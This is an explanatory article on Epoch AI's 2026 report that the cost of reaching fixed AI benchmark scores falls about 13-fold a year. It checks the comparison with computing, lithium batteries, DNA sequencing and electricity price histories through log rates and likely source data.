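# Epoch AI's comparison of falling AI costs with computing, batteries, DNA sequencing and electricity

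## What Epoch AI claimed and how rates of decline are expressed

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies what drives progress in artificial intelligence, measures AI systems' capabilities and forecasts their economic effects. In September 2026 it reported that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. It compared that rate with the price histories of DNA sequencing, computing, lithium batteries and electricity, and concluded that none of those prices had fallen as fast.

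Epoch's *For press* page describes it as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit" founded in 2022 and lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a UK government department among its collaborators. OpenAI also made both models in the report's best-known example. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director said its mission was to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. Donors pay for most of the work. The grants on Epoch AI's *Funders* page include $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, in October 2026, the month after the report came out.

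### The two publications and the claim

The full report is *The plunging price of thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. The web page's metadata lists only Roodman, but Elliot Stewart credits both researchers in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A commentary in the Chinese technology and business outlet Huxiu, *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026) ("When 'thinking' starts to get as cheap as electricity"), dates the report to September 22. That fits with a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), which linked to the report the next morning. On September 28, Roodman and Lynette Bye published a short summary on Epoch's Substack, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026).

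According to Epoch AI's summary, the price of AI has fallen 13-fold a year. That is four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity, for which the record ends in 1973.

Epoch has worded the ranking in several ways, some stronger than others. In the body of the summary, Roodman and Bye hedge, writing that AI's pace "seems to be" faster than that of any other transformative technology. Their title drops the hedge. Epoch's one-line description of the full report names only the four technologies but makes a stronger claim about them, that AI's cost is falling faster than theirs "ever fell". Stewart at one point limits the claim to the technologies that the researchers compared. Four long-run averages are enough to support Stewart's version. To show that none of the four ever fell as fast, Epoch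 would also need the rates from their fastest periods of decline, and "any other transformative technology" includes many that are not on the chart. Roodman and Bye partly concede this when they joke about the missing price data for the wheel.

Roodman and Bye write that AI costs fell 13-fold a year over the past five years, but they calculated the cost of reaching benchmark scores for only the last three. For the earlier period, back to OpenAI's full release of GPT-3 in November 2021, they rely on what they call "coarser evidence".

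### Tokens, answers and the cost of a fixed score

An AI model is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data so that it can answer questions or write text and code. Most of the training happens before release. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer, and it costs something every time. Epoch's figure covers only inference, which can get cheaper while training budgets rise. The commentary in Huxiu argues that this is normal for the industry, because the newest capabilities get more expensive to create even as older ones become cheap to reproduce. An earlier Epoch newsletter, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, argues that although users pay for inference with each use, the burden may not last because the cost of reaching a given capability drops so quickly.

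AI companies usually charge for inference by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. They post one price for input tokens (the question, plus any documents that come with it) and a higher one for output tokens. The bill for a single query is then simple to work out. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking*, the documentation for a Stanford group's measuring software, has the formula:

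cost = (input tokens ÷ 1 million) × input price + (output tokens ÷ 1 million) × output price

The same page lists GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token question costs 0.25 cents and a 500-token answer costs 0.5 cents.

Since prices come in this form, the obvious way to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper is to follow the price per million tokens. The trouble is that people want answers, and the number of tokens in an answer varies. Take an invented case. In the first year a model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 500 of them to solve a certain physics problem, so the solution costs half a cent. A year later a new model costs only $2 per million, but it works through the problem at length and uses 4,000 tokens. The token has become 80% cheaper. The solution now costs 0.8 cents, which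 is 60% more than before. (For simplicity this ignores the input tokens.)

Reasoning models produce long intermediate work before they answer, and customers pay for that work as output even when the provider hides it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on token pricing, reports that reasoning models use substantially more tokens per task and have token prices 10 to 80 times those of other models, but that competition shrank this price premium within two quarters.

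The cost of an answer varies even when the model and its token price stay the same. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, five times each at default settings. The median attempt cost about 4 cents and the most expensive 53 cents. Moon also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who compared models' listed token prices with their actual costs on various tasks. In roughly one in three of 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more.

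Token prices can also make the decline look slower than it is to anyone who follows a single model. Sellers seldom cut the price of a model already on the market. More often, a better model comes out at a similar price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the posted token prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and that nearly all of the improvement in value came from new models.

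Epoch avoids both problems by fixing the result and letting everything else vary. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The fixed-performance cost, which Epoch calls the "price of thought", is the lowest cost, at a given date, of running an AI model that reaches a set score on such a benchmark. Because this measure counts the total cost of reaching the score, a model with expensive tokens can cost less than one with cheap tokens if it needs far fewer of them. The model can come from any company. Epoch applied this measure to five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

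The phrase "price of thought" is too broad, because Epoch tracks the price of reaching a test score, as the Huxiu commentary points out, and a sales negotiation or a legal judgment is a different product. Skye Jacobs, in TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), adds that the figure is not the average price of AI products or tasks. It tracks the cheapest way to reach each score, and many customers don't buy the cheapest option, because they want the newest model or find switching inconvenient.

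### Converting between rates

A price that falls 47% in a quarter keeps 53% of its value. The next quarter's fall applies to what is left, so the quarters multiply:

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.079

After a year, about 7.9% of the starting price remains. That is a yearly fall of 92%, or a halving about every 3.3 months. It is also a 12.7-fold fall, meaning the final price is the starting price divided by 12.7. Epoch's figure of 13 differs only because of rounding, since a quarterly fall between 46.5% and 47.5% produces a yearly fall between about 12.2-fold and 13.2-fold.

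The table below converts other quarterly rates in the same way. Only the 47% comes from Epoch, and the conversions are arithmetic. The log rate in the fifth column is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the price.

| Fall per quarter | Price left after a year | Yearly fall, as a multiple | Yearly fall, in percent | Log rate per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.5-fold | 34% | 0.42 | 20 months |
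| 25% | 32% | 3.2-fold | 68% | 1.15 | 7.2 months |
| 47% | 7.9% | 12.7-fold | 92% | 2.54 | 3.3 months |
| 50% | 6.3% | 16-fold | 94% | 2.77 | 3.0 months |
| 75% | 0.4% | 256-fold | 99.6% | 5.55 | 1.5 months |

Percentages are a poor way to compare declines this fast. A price that falls 47% a quarter falls 12.7-fold in a year, while one that falls 50% a quarter falls 16-fold. Yearly percentages are worse because they are all close to 100. From the same starting price, a buyer pays about twenty times as much after a 92% fall as after a 99.6% fall.

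The log rate avoids this, and it also copes with records of different lengths. Its definition is:

log rate = ln(start price ÷ end price) ÷ years

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the power to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give a number. A 13-fold fall in one year has a log rate of ln 13, or about 2.6. For slow declines, the log rate and the percentage are nearly equal, so Zhu, who uses logs throughout, can report the 7% yearly fall in posted prices as 0.07. For fast declines they differ, because the log rate can exceed 1 but a price cannot fall by more than 100%.

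The records in Epoch's chart differ greatly in length. In Stewart's reproduction, the line for AI covers 2021 to 2026 and the line for electricity covers 1892 to 1973, so comparing their total falls isn't very informative. But if a price drops by the same proportion every year, its logarithm falls by the same amount every year. Dividing the total fall in the logarithm by the number of years therefore gives the same result for a short record as for a long one.

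Suppose one product's price falls 100-fold over twenty years and another's falls 10-fold over two. The first price falls more in total, but the second falls five times as fast. Its log rate is ln 10 ÷ 2, or 1.15 per year, compared with ln 100 ÷ 20, or 0.23 per year, for the first.

However, "five times as fast" depends on the unit. In yearly percentages, the same two products fell 21% and 68%, a ratio of a little over three. In yearly multiples, they fell 1.26-fold and 3.16-fold, a ratio of 2.5. Of the three ratios, only the ratio of log rates, which is five, reproduces Epoch's multiples. It is also the ratio of the times the two prices take to fall by the same proportion. The first product's price halves every three years and the second's about every seven months, which is five times as often.

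Epoch's multiples therefore translate into halving times. If AI's price falls exactly 13-fold a year, it halves every 3.2 months, and a technology whose price falls four times more slowly takes four times as long to halve. Calculated from the published, rounded figures, the average halving time was about 13 months for DNA sequencing, about 19 or 20 months for computing, nearly five years for lithium batteries, and between 14 and 15 years for electricity.

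These rates are averages over whole records. The log rate uses only the first price, the last price and the number of years between them, so a price that fell steadily for forty years gets the same rate as one that fell by the same total in the first ten years and then stayed flat. Measured over only those ten years, the second price's rate would be four times as high.

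## How Epoch measured the falling cost of AI

Epoch's figure of 47% a quarter is an average over many price histories, one for each score on each benchmark. The researchers recorded what it cost models to answer the questions on five benchmarks, found the lowest cost of reaching each score at each date, and calculated how fast that cost fell. Roodman and Bye link to the data and code on GitHub, so anyone can rerun the calculation.

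### The five benchmarks

In their summary, Roodman and Bye name only one of the five benchmarks, GPQA Diamond. TechSpot mentions two more, a set of chess puzzles and FrontierMath, which is Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The other two are probably a second game benchmark and a second mathematics benchmark, because Roodman and Bye give a range of rates for each of those subjects.

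Epoch's other work narrows the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one rating per model. Its list of in-house tests includes only one other set of game puzzles, Mystery Game Puzzles. There are more candidates in mathematics, because FrontierMath has a separate top tier and Epoch also runs two tests in the style of school mathematics competitions.

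In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, a model sees 100 chess positions and has to pick the best move in each. Epoch generated the positions with a program, and they appear nowhere else. Each has a single best move according to Stockfish, a chess engine. *Mystery Game Puzzles* works much the same way, but Epoch won't reveal the game, the prompt, example positions or transcripts.

New positions and a secret game protect against contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Contamination inflates scores and can badly distort a price series. Zhu found that leaving out suspect benchmarks changed a price index by 0.49 log points a year.

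The score thresholds need some care as well. Roodman and Bye's best-known example, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, uses a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, while TechSpot gives Epoch's threshold on the same test as 81.25%. These are probably the same threshold. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. Applied to a raw score of 81.25%, that correction gives:

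(81.25 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.75

If Epoch made the same correction in its price report, a model at "75%" actually answers about four questions in five correctly.

### From test runs to a cost frontier

A test run has to produce the model's score and its average cost per question. The cost has to be an average because the same model's answers vary so much in cost, as Moon's tests showed.

Even the average isn't fixed, because users can let many reasoning models work for a longer or shorter time. Longer work costs more and often raises the score, so it's hard to compare two models from one test result each. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* gives an example from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy. OpenAI's o1 scored between 8% and 32%, and versions of the later o3 scored between 76% and 88%. Nobody had tested the two systems at the same cost, so this large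 gap doesn't show how much better o3 was for the same money.

According to Huxiu, Epoch drew a curve for each model showing how its score changes with cost. Epoch then overlaid the curves of many models and, for each score, took the cheapest point on any of them. The line through those points is the cost frontier.

The following numbers are invented. Models A and B are on sale in the first quarter, and Model C joins them in the second.

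| Model | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for 1 cent | 75% for 10 cents |
| B | 65% for 2 cents | 75% for 4 cents |
| C | 70% for 1.5 cents | 75% for 2 cents |

In the first quarter, the cheapest way to score 75% is Model B, at 4 cents a question. For 60%, it is Model A, at 1 cent. No model scored exactly 70%, but that is halfway between Model B's two scores. Interpolating along its curve gives a cost of about 2.8 cents, which is halfway between 2 and 4 cents on a logarithmic scale.

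When Model C comes out, the cost of scoring 75% falls by 50%, from 4 cents to 2. The cost of scoring 70% falls by 47%, from 2.8 cents to 1.5. The cost of scoring 60% doesn't change, because Model A is still the cheapest option. So one new model produces three different rates of decline on the same benchmark.

### From the frontier to a single rate

Averaging the three declines as log rates gives a fall of about 36% for the quarter. Epoch had to do something similar for many more scores and dates. Roodman and Bye give the resulting rates without the equation behind them, but the simplest model that produces a figure of this kind is:

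ln C(s, t) = a(s) − r × t

Here C(s, t) is the lowest cost of reaching score s at time t, a(s) is a separate starting level for each score, and r is the log rate of decline shared by all scores. Fitting the equation means choosing the values of a(s) and r that bring it closest to the observed costs. If t is in years, r = 2.54 corresponds to Epoch's 47% decline a quarter.

Without separate starting levels, the calculation would mix the falling cost of reaching a given score with the higher cost of reaching harder ones. The shared rate is a simplification, since costs fall at different speeds on different benchmarks. Other models and ways of counting give other results, as Huxiu points out, so 47% is best understood as a reasonable central value.

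### Results by subject

The first three columns of this table contain Epoch's published results. The log rates and halving times are calculations from the quarterly figures.

| What Epoch measured | Fall per quarter | Yearly fall, as a multiple | Log rate per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold | 2.5 | 3.3 months |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | 2.0–2.2 | 3.7–4.2 months |
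| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8–2.9 | 2.8–3.0 months |
| A newly reached score | 66% | 75-fold | 4.3 | 1.9 months |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold | 1.5 | 5.4 months |

The overall 47% figure falls between the results for games and those for mathematics. By log rate, the fastest mathematics result is about one and a half times the slowest game result. But the slowest game result is still about three times the average rate for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the four comparison technologies, so Epoch's ranking doesn't depend on including mathematics.

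Contamination might explain part of the gap, because it could help a cheap model on widely published mathematics problems but not on chess positions that Epoch made up. The gap might also exist because AI companies work harder on mathematics, which they advertise and customers care about, than on board games. Epoch says chess has little broader significance. The averages alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

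Averages also don't show how unevenly costs fall. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Some of the other tasks improved steadily. TechSpot concludes that no single cost curve fits every kind of reasoning.

Jumps like this are a normal result of the method. The frontier moves only when someone finds a cheaper way to reach a score, usually because a new model has come out. Few models can reach the score on a hard benchmark, so the line may stay flat for a long time. The average rate of decline then depends a lot on when the measurement stops. If a cost stays at $1 for a year and then falls to 5 cents over the next six months, it falls by an average of 39% a quarter over the full eighteen months, but not at all over the first twelve. Epoch published its report in September 2026, soon after the drop on FrontierMath,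 and an edition from that spring would have shown a slower decline on that benchmark.

Epoch found errors in the original version of FrontierMath and replaced it. In the three lower tiers, 43% of the problems had errors, so a perfect model could score only 57% there. Huxiu gives 25% on FrontierMath as an example of a threshold. A model with that score on the original version had solved about 44% of the sound problems, so a cost series that mixed the two versions without a correction would compare different levels of ability.

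### Why new abilities get cheaper fastest

In Epoch's results, how fast costs fall depends most on how long ago models first reached a given score. The cost of reaching a score falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when models first reach it, and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later.

Roodman and Bye describe this as falling "half as fast", which is true of the quarterly percentages. But Epoch uses log rates to compare AI with other technologies, and by log rate the later pace is only a little over a third of the earlier one. That later pace is still more than twice the average for DNA sequencing.

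The 13-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to the price of any particular ability. If the log rate of price decline falls steadily over the two years, a score becomes about 350 times cheaper to reach, compared with 169 times at a constant 13-fold a year. The decline slows to 13-fold a year after about fifteen months. A buyer who waits for a new ability to get cheaper will gain most in the first few months, and one who already uses an old, cheap ability should expect much smaller savings.

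Roodman and Bye suggest one possible reason for the slowdown. The first company to reach a level of performance can charge a premium for it until competitors catch up and the technology improves. Once the premium is gone, only technical improvements keep lowering the price. Huxiu lists several such improvements, including distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one) and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on less hardware). The newest abilities are also the most valuable, which gives competitors the most reason to copy them.

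This explanation involves profit margins, so it applies to the prices customers pay. The cost of running the model can change differently. In a comment on the Substack summary, the economist Nils Lehr argued that prices are falling partly because investors cover AI companies' losses. He expected the curve to be much flatter if Epoch added those losses to its figures.

Costs may also fall steeply because the first model to reach a score is often the best one available, running with a large budget. At the high-budget end of a model's curve, a few extra points can be very expensive. In the invented example, Model A needed ten times as much money to get from 60% to 75%. A slightly better model can reach the same score without that extra spending, so the cost drops sharply even if nobody was charging a premium.

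A score's age is also hard to separate from its difficulty. Epoch has about three years of measurements, so only the easier scores, which models had reached by about the middle of 2024, have a two-year history. The fall in cost may not slow in the same way for the harder scores that models reached in 2026.

### Three measured years and two estimated ones

Epoch's benchmark measurements begin in 2023. TechSpot describes the earlier figures, which go back to GPT-3's full release in November 2021, as estimates from research and extrapolated trends.

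The direct measurements don't go back further partly because Epoch has too few scores for models from before 2023 to include them in its Capabilities Index. GPT-3 was also far too weak for tests like FrontierMath, and Epoch can't measure the cost of a score that no model could reach. Estimates for those years have to use easier tests. In an earlier study of token prices, which found declines of between 9- and 900-fold a year, Epoch used GPT-3's score on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, as one of its thresholds.

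The extension greatly increases the total fall. At 13-fold a year, costs drop about 2,200-fold in three years and about 370,000-fold in five. The AI line in Epoch's chart starts in 2021, so much of its drop comes from the years with the weakest evidence.

The yearly rate is less sensitive to mistakes in the early estimates. If costs had fallen only 5-fold a year in the first two years and 13-fold a year in the next three, the average over all five would be about 9-fold, still more than three times the rate for DNA sequencing. Such a mistake could therefore change Epoch's multiples a good deal without changing the ranking of the technologies.

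### Epoch's caveats

Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market and for how its price compares with that of other technologies. They believe their numbers represent reality reasonably well but tell readers not to treat them as exact. According to Huxiu, Epoch also acknowledges that benchmarks differ from real work and that different abilities aren't naturally comparable. A 10-point gain in chess and a 10-point gain in physics have no common unit, so an average of the two depends on how much weight each gets.

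In a comment on the summary, a reader who signs as Mira pointed out that a company using AI for open-ended tasks also pays for failed attempts, for checking the results and for a person to approve them. Mira expects the cost of a finished and checked task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Epoch's figures don't show whether this is right, because a benchmark question comes with a correct answer and costs almost nothing to check.

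Epoch AI's newsletter about the decline of classic benchmarks also describes GPQA, the test in Epoch's best-known example, as "clearly saturated", meaning that top models score so close to the maximum that the test hardly distinguishes between them. Epoch can still use GPQA Diamond to measure the cost of reaching 75%, but the test has few new, harder scores left to track, and the cost of reaching such scores falls fastest.

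## The four comparison series: computing, batteries, DNA sequencing and electricity

Roodman and Bye published Epoch's multiples but left the rates for the four older technologies out of their summary. AI costs fall at a log rate of about 2.55 per year, midway between the values for a 47% quarterly fall and a 13-fold yearly one. Dividing 2.55 by the multiples (4, 6, 18 and 54) gives the log rates in this table, which we then convert to yearly falls.

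| Technology | Epoch's multiple | Log rate per year | Price fall per year | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% | about two decades |
| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 35% | 1940–2001 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% | 1991–2024 |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.047 | 5% | 1892–1973 |

The price of DNA sequencing fell by 47% a year, the same percentage that Epoch gives for AI's price decline per quarter. The figures match because AI's price is falling four times as fast as sequencing's did.

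Epoch rounded its multiples, so the recovered rates are approximate. A multiple of six could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5, which puts computing's log rate between 0.39 and 0.46. The historical price records are a better check. Roodman and Bye don't name their sources in the summary, but we can identify likely ones from the years and total falls that TechSpot reports.

### Computing

According to TechSpot, Epoch's computing record starts in 1940, ends in 2001 and shows costs falling by hundreds of billions of times. A well-known study by the Yale economist William Nordhaus fits all three details. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus found that computing performance per dollar, after inflation, grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Over 61 years, that adds up to:

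1.55^61 ≈ 400 billion

The log rate is ln 1.55, or 0.44. Dividing 2.55 by 0.44 gives 5.8, which rounds to Epoch's six.

Nordhaus revised *The Progress of Computing* several times. The September 2001 version still had a rate of 55% a year, but a March 2002 version had close to 50% for 1940 to 2002. At 50% a year, the total improvement would be only about 80 billion-fold, so Epoch probably used one of the 2001 versions. The lower rate would change the multiple only slightly, to 6.3.

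A 55% yearly gain in performance per dollar equals the 35% yearly price fall in the table. If a dollar buys 1.55 times as much computing as it did a year ago, a fixed amount of computing costs 1 ÷ 1.55, or about 65%, of what it did. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives the same rate as a tenfold improvement roughly every five years.

Nordhaus calculated the price of a million standard computer instructions in 1998 dollars. He spread the cost of each machine over the time people would use it, assuming 2,000 hours a year. He charged 10% of the machine's value for interest and 30% for depreciation, and added operating costs.

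A hypothetical computer costs $1,000 and carries out a billion instructions a second. Interest and depreciation come to $400 in the first year. In 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds, it carries out 7.2 billion batches of a million instructions. Without operating costs, each batch costs about six millionths of a cent, close to Nordhaus's 2001 figure of about ten millionths of a cent.

Speed was harder to measure, because no single test suits both a wartime calculator and a modern PC, so Nordhaus joined several measures together. For the early machines he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based on memory, word length and the time needed to add and multiply, with addition given seven times the weight of multiplication. For later machines he used benchmark programs. He also took much of his data from Moravec, whose chart *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998)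 shows how much computing power $1,000 would buy.

Nordhaus found that estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. Over 61 years, a threefold error in the starting price would change the log rate by only 0.018 per year, so Epoch's multiple would still round to six.

The revised study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), covers 253 devices instead of 107 and continues to 2006. A million units of computing power cost about $26 on the median machine of the 1940s and about $0.00000000014 on the median machine of 2000 to 2006, both in 2006 dollars. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 190 billion. Between the midpoints of the two periods, the log rate is again 0.44.

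Using a different kind of price index would change the result much more than these revisions do. The US government's index for computers tracks the prices of components and features, such as memory and processor speed, while Nordhaus tracked the cost of performing calculations. Between 1970 and 2001, the price fell 49% a year by his measure and 12% a year by the official index. Part of the gap arises because the official index also covers printers and other equipment. With a 12% yearly fall, AI would be getting cheaper about 20 times as fast as computing, and computing's price decline would be slightly slower than that of lithium batteries. Nordhaus's measure matches Epoch's AI figure better because both track the cost of a result.

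The cost of computation began to fall around the Second World War, when relays and then vacuum tubes replaced mechanical parts. Transistors came into computers in the 1950s and microprocessors in the 1970s. Nordhaus found that the cost barely fell during the age of mechanical calculators but fell almost continuously afterward, even as one technology replaced another.

### Why the computing series isn't Moore's law

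Some coverage of Epoch's report refers to Moore's law instead of the price of computation. For example, Jon Martindale of Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *The price of AI is crashing* (2026) that AI's price was falling faster than "the rate of Moore's Law".

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* lists 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip, in 1971, and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of 2000, which works out to a doubling every 2.05 years. Moore's law doesn't cover the price of chips, and the paper treats the fall in that price as a separate, though closely related, observation.

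Turning Moore's law into a price requires an extra assumption. If a chip always costs the same, the cost per transistor halves every two years, which gives:

log rate = ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35

By that measure, AI's price is falling a little over seven times as fast as Moore's law, so Martindale's headline is correct. Epoch's comparison is different, and its multiple for computing is six.

The price of computation fell faster than 0.35 a year because a computer's speed depends on more than its transistor count. Engineers also made processors run more cycles per second. The price had already been falling for about three decades before the first microprocessor, so Moore's law can't explain the early part of Nordhaus's record.

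Epoch AI's earlier study of graphics chips, *Trends in GPU price performance*, defines Moore's law in terms of transistor density. To compare it with the chips' speed, the study has to assume that calculations per second also double every two years.

### Lithium batteries

The battery series is the easiest to check, because TechSpot gives both its years and its total fall. Prices fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024:

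log rate = ln 100 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.14

Dividing 2.55 by 0.14 gives 18, the multiple Epoch reported. TechSpot's figure is approximate, but a more precise one would change the result little. If the true fall were 80-fold, the multiple would be 19.

Battery prices are usually given in dollars per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. The buyer pays once for the capacity and can then charge and discharge the battery many times. *Ode to relentless engineering* (Duraisamy, 2026) puts the price of lithium-ion cells in the early 1990s at thousands of dollars per kilowatt-hour. A 100-fold fall would bring the price to tens of dollars.

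Epoch's likely source for most of this period is a 2021 study by Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik, who combined many price records for lithium-ion cells. They found that the price per unit of capacity, after inflation, had fallen about 97% since the cells first went on sale in 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell 13% a year, the same rate Epoch's multiple implies.

The 97% fall is a 33-fold drop, not a 100-fold one. Ziegler and Trancik's data stopped several years before 2024, so Epoch must have added later prices, and those would have to show another threefold drop. Such a drop is consistent with *Economic AI*, where the investment firm Robeco says that lithium-ion batteries became more than 99% cheaper over 30 years.

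Ziegler and Trancik also found that the price fell about 20% each time the cumulative size of the market doubled. This is an example of Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The pattern doesn't show why the cost falls. In a separate study with Juhyun Song, they traced most of the decline between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to research and development, especially in chemistry and materials. Larger factories and other economies of scale were the second-largest contributor. Much of the progress came from storing more energy in the same amount of material.

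### DNA sequencing

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical units, or bases. TechSpot says only that the cost record spans more than two decades. The best-known record of that length comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which collected costs from the sequencing centers it funded. This record starts in 2001 and is the most likely source for Epoch's series.

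NHGRI published two sets of sequencing costs, one per million bases and one per human-sized genome. Both are in dollars unadjusted for inflation. The log rates and multiples below are calculated from NHGRI's rounded figures.

| What NHGRI priced | September 2001 | May 2022 | Total fall | Log rate per year | AI's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million bases | $5,300 | 0.6 cents | about 880,000-fold | 0.66 | 3.9 |
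| A human-sized genome | $95 million | $525 | about 180,000-fold | 0.59 | 4.4 |

Either series gives Epoch's multiple of four after rounding. The total falls in cost differ nearly fivefold because newer machines produce much shorter pieces of DNA than older ones did. Laboratories assemble a genome by reading each stretch several times and combining the overlapping pieces, and with shorter pieces they need about 30 readings of each stretch instead of about six. The cost per genome has therefore fallen more slowly than the cost per base.

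Robeco says that the cost of sequencing fell more than 99% between 2003 and 2013. This is consistent with Epoch's rate but too imprecise to confirm it. At a log rate of 0.64 per year, the cost would fall 99.8%, or about 600-fold, in ten years, whereas a 99% fall is only 100-fold.

Laboratories cut the cost of sequencing mainly by changing the method. Older machines read a few DNA fragments at a time. From about 2008, the centers switched to machines that read millions in parallel, which spread the cost of chemicals, equipment and labor over far more bases. Machines have kept improving. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), an update to a long-running record of prices per base, describes one that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of a person's time to start a run.

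NHGRI's figures are costs at large research centers and leave out some of the later work of interpreting a genome, so they differ from the price a patient pays for a test.

### Electricity

Electricity has the slowest decline and the least certain source. TechSpot doesn't give the total fall in price, so it has to be calculated from the multiple. At a log rate of 0.047 per year, the price would have fallen about 46-fold between 1892 and 1973.

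One possible source for Epoch's electricity data is the historian Richard Hirsh's book *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989). *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm Bond, uses the book for a similar chart comparing the costs of electric power, computer memory and a 75-word answer from ChatGPT. The chart covers about 80 years, roughly the length of Epoch's electricity record. Bond notes that each line starts with the first year of available data, not necessarily the first year of the technology. The electricity line starts about a decade after Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882.

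The electricity series probably uses the price per kilowatt-hour delivered to a customer. Unlike the battery price, this is the price of energy the customer uses up.

Epoch's rate for electricity makes sense only if the series is adjusted for inflation. American households paid about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1973. Without the adjustment, a 46-fold fall would mean they paid more than a dollar in 1892. But consumer prices rose about fivefold between those years, so the adjusted fall implies a price of about 23 cents in 1892 money, close to the roughly 20 cents that early power companies charged.

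Power companies cut their costs by building ever larger steam turbines and running them at higher temperatures and pressures, which produced more electricity from each ton of coal. They also signed up factories, streetcar lines and homes that used power at different times of day, so expensive equipment stood idle less often. Hirsh argues that turbines stopped improving during the 1960s, when engineers reached the limits of their materials and the largest new units proved unreliable.

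### The effect of inflation

Nordhaus's computing prices and Ziegler and Trancik's battery prices are adjusted for inflation, and the prices in Epoch's electricity source probably are too. NHGRI's DNA sequencing costs are not adjusted, and neither is Epoch's best-known AI example, a fall from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question.

Mixing inflation-adjusted and unadjusted prices has little effect on the fast declines. Adjusting for inflation of 3% a year would raise AI's log rate from 2.55 to 2.58. US consumer prices rose about 4% a year between 1940 and 2001, so computing's log rate without an inflation adjustment would be about 0.40 instead of 0.44. AI's log rate would then be 6.4 times computing's, which still rounds to six.

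Adjusting for inflation has a much larger effect on electricity, because inflation was nearly half as fast as the inflation-adjusted decline in its price. Without the adjustment, the price of electricity fell only about 2.7% a year, and AI's price would be falling more than 90 times as fast. Epoch's figure of 54 times is fairer, because a price that stays flat while other prices rise has fallen in real terms.

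### How the multiples change with the measure

The endpoints of the battery record confirm that Epoch's multiples are ratios of log rates. The table shows how all four multiples change under other measures of the same declines. All figures are calculated from Epoch's rounded results.

| AI compared with | Log rates (Epoch's method) | Yearly fold-changes | Yearly percentage falls | Quarterly percentage falls |
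|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Computing | 6 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 11 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Electricity | 54 | 12 | 20 | 40 |

The technologies rank in the same order in every column, because a price with a higher log rate also has a larger fold-change and a larger percentage fall, but the gaps between them differ from column to column. Electricity and batteries are almost level when compared by yearly fold-change. Electricity's price fell 1.05-fold a year and battery prices fell 1.15-fold, so dividing AI's 13-fold yearly fall by either number gives a similar answer. Even a price that never changed would get a multiple of only 13.

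Comparing percentage declines instead of log rates makes all four multiples smaller, by an amount that depends on the length of the period. AI's price falls 20 times as fast as electricity's did if the comparison uses yearly percentages, and 40 times as fast if it uses quarterly ones. The ratio of log rates is 54 for either period.

Computing's price has still fallen much further in total than AI's. If AI's price had fallen 13-fold a year since 2021 and kept doing so, its total fall would match computing's 400 billion-fold fall in about 2032.

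## How the choice of years affects the comparison

Epoch compared three years of AI prices with records for the other technologies that span from about two decades to 81 years. Long records mix fast years with slow ones, so AI's price might appear to fall fastest only because its short record doesn't yet include a slowdown. One way to test this is to compare AI with the fastest short periods in the older records.

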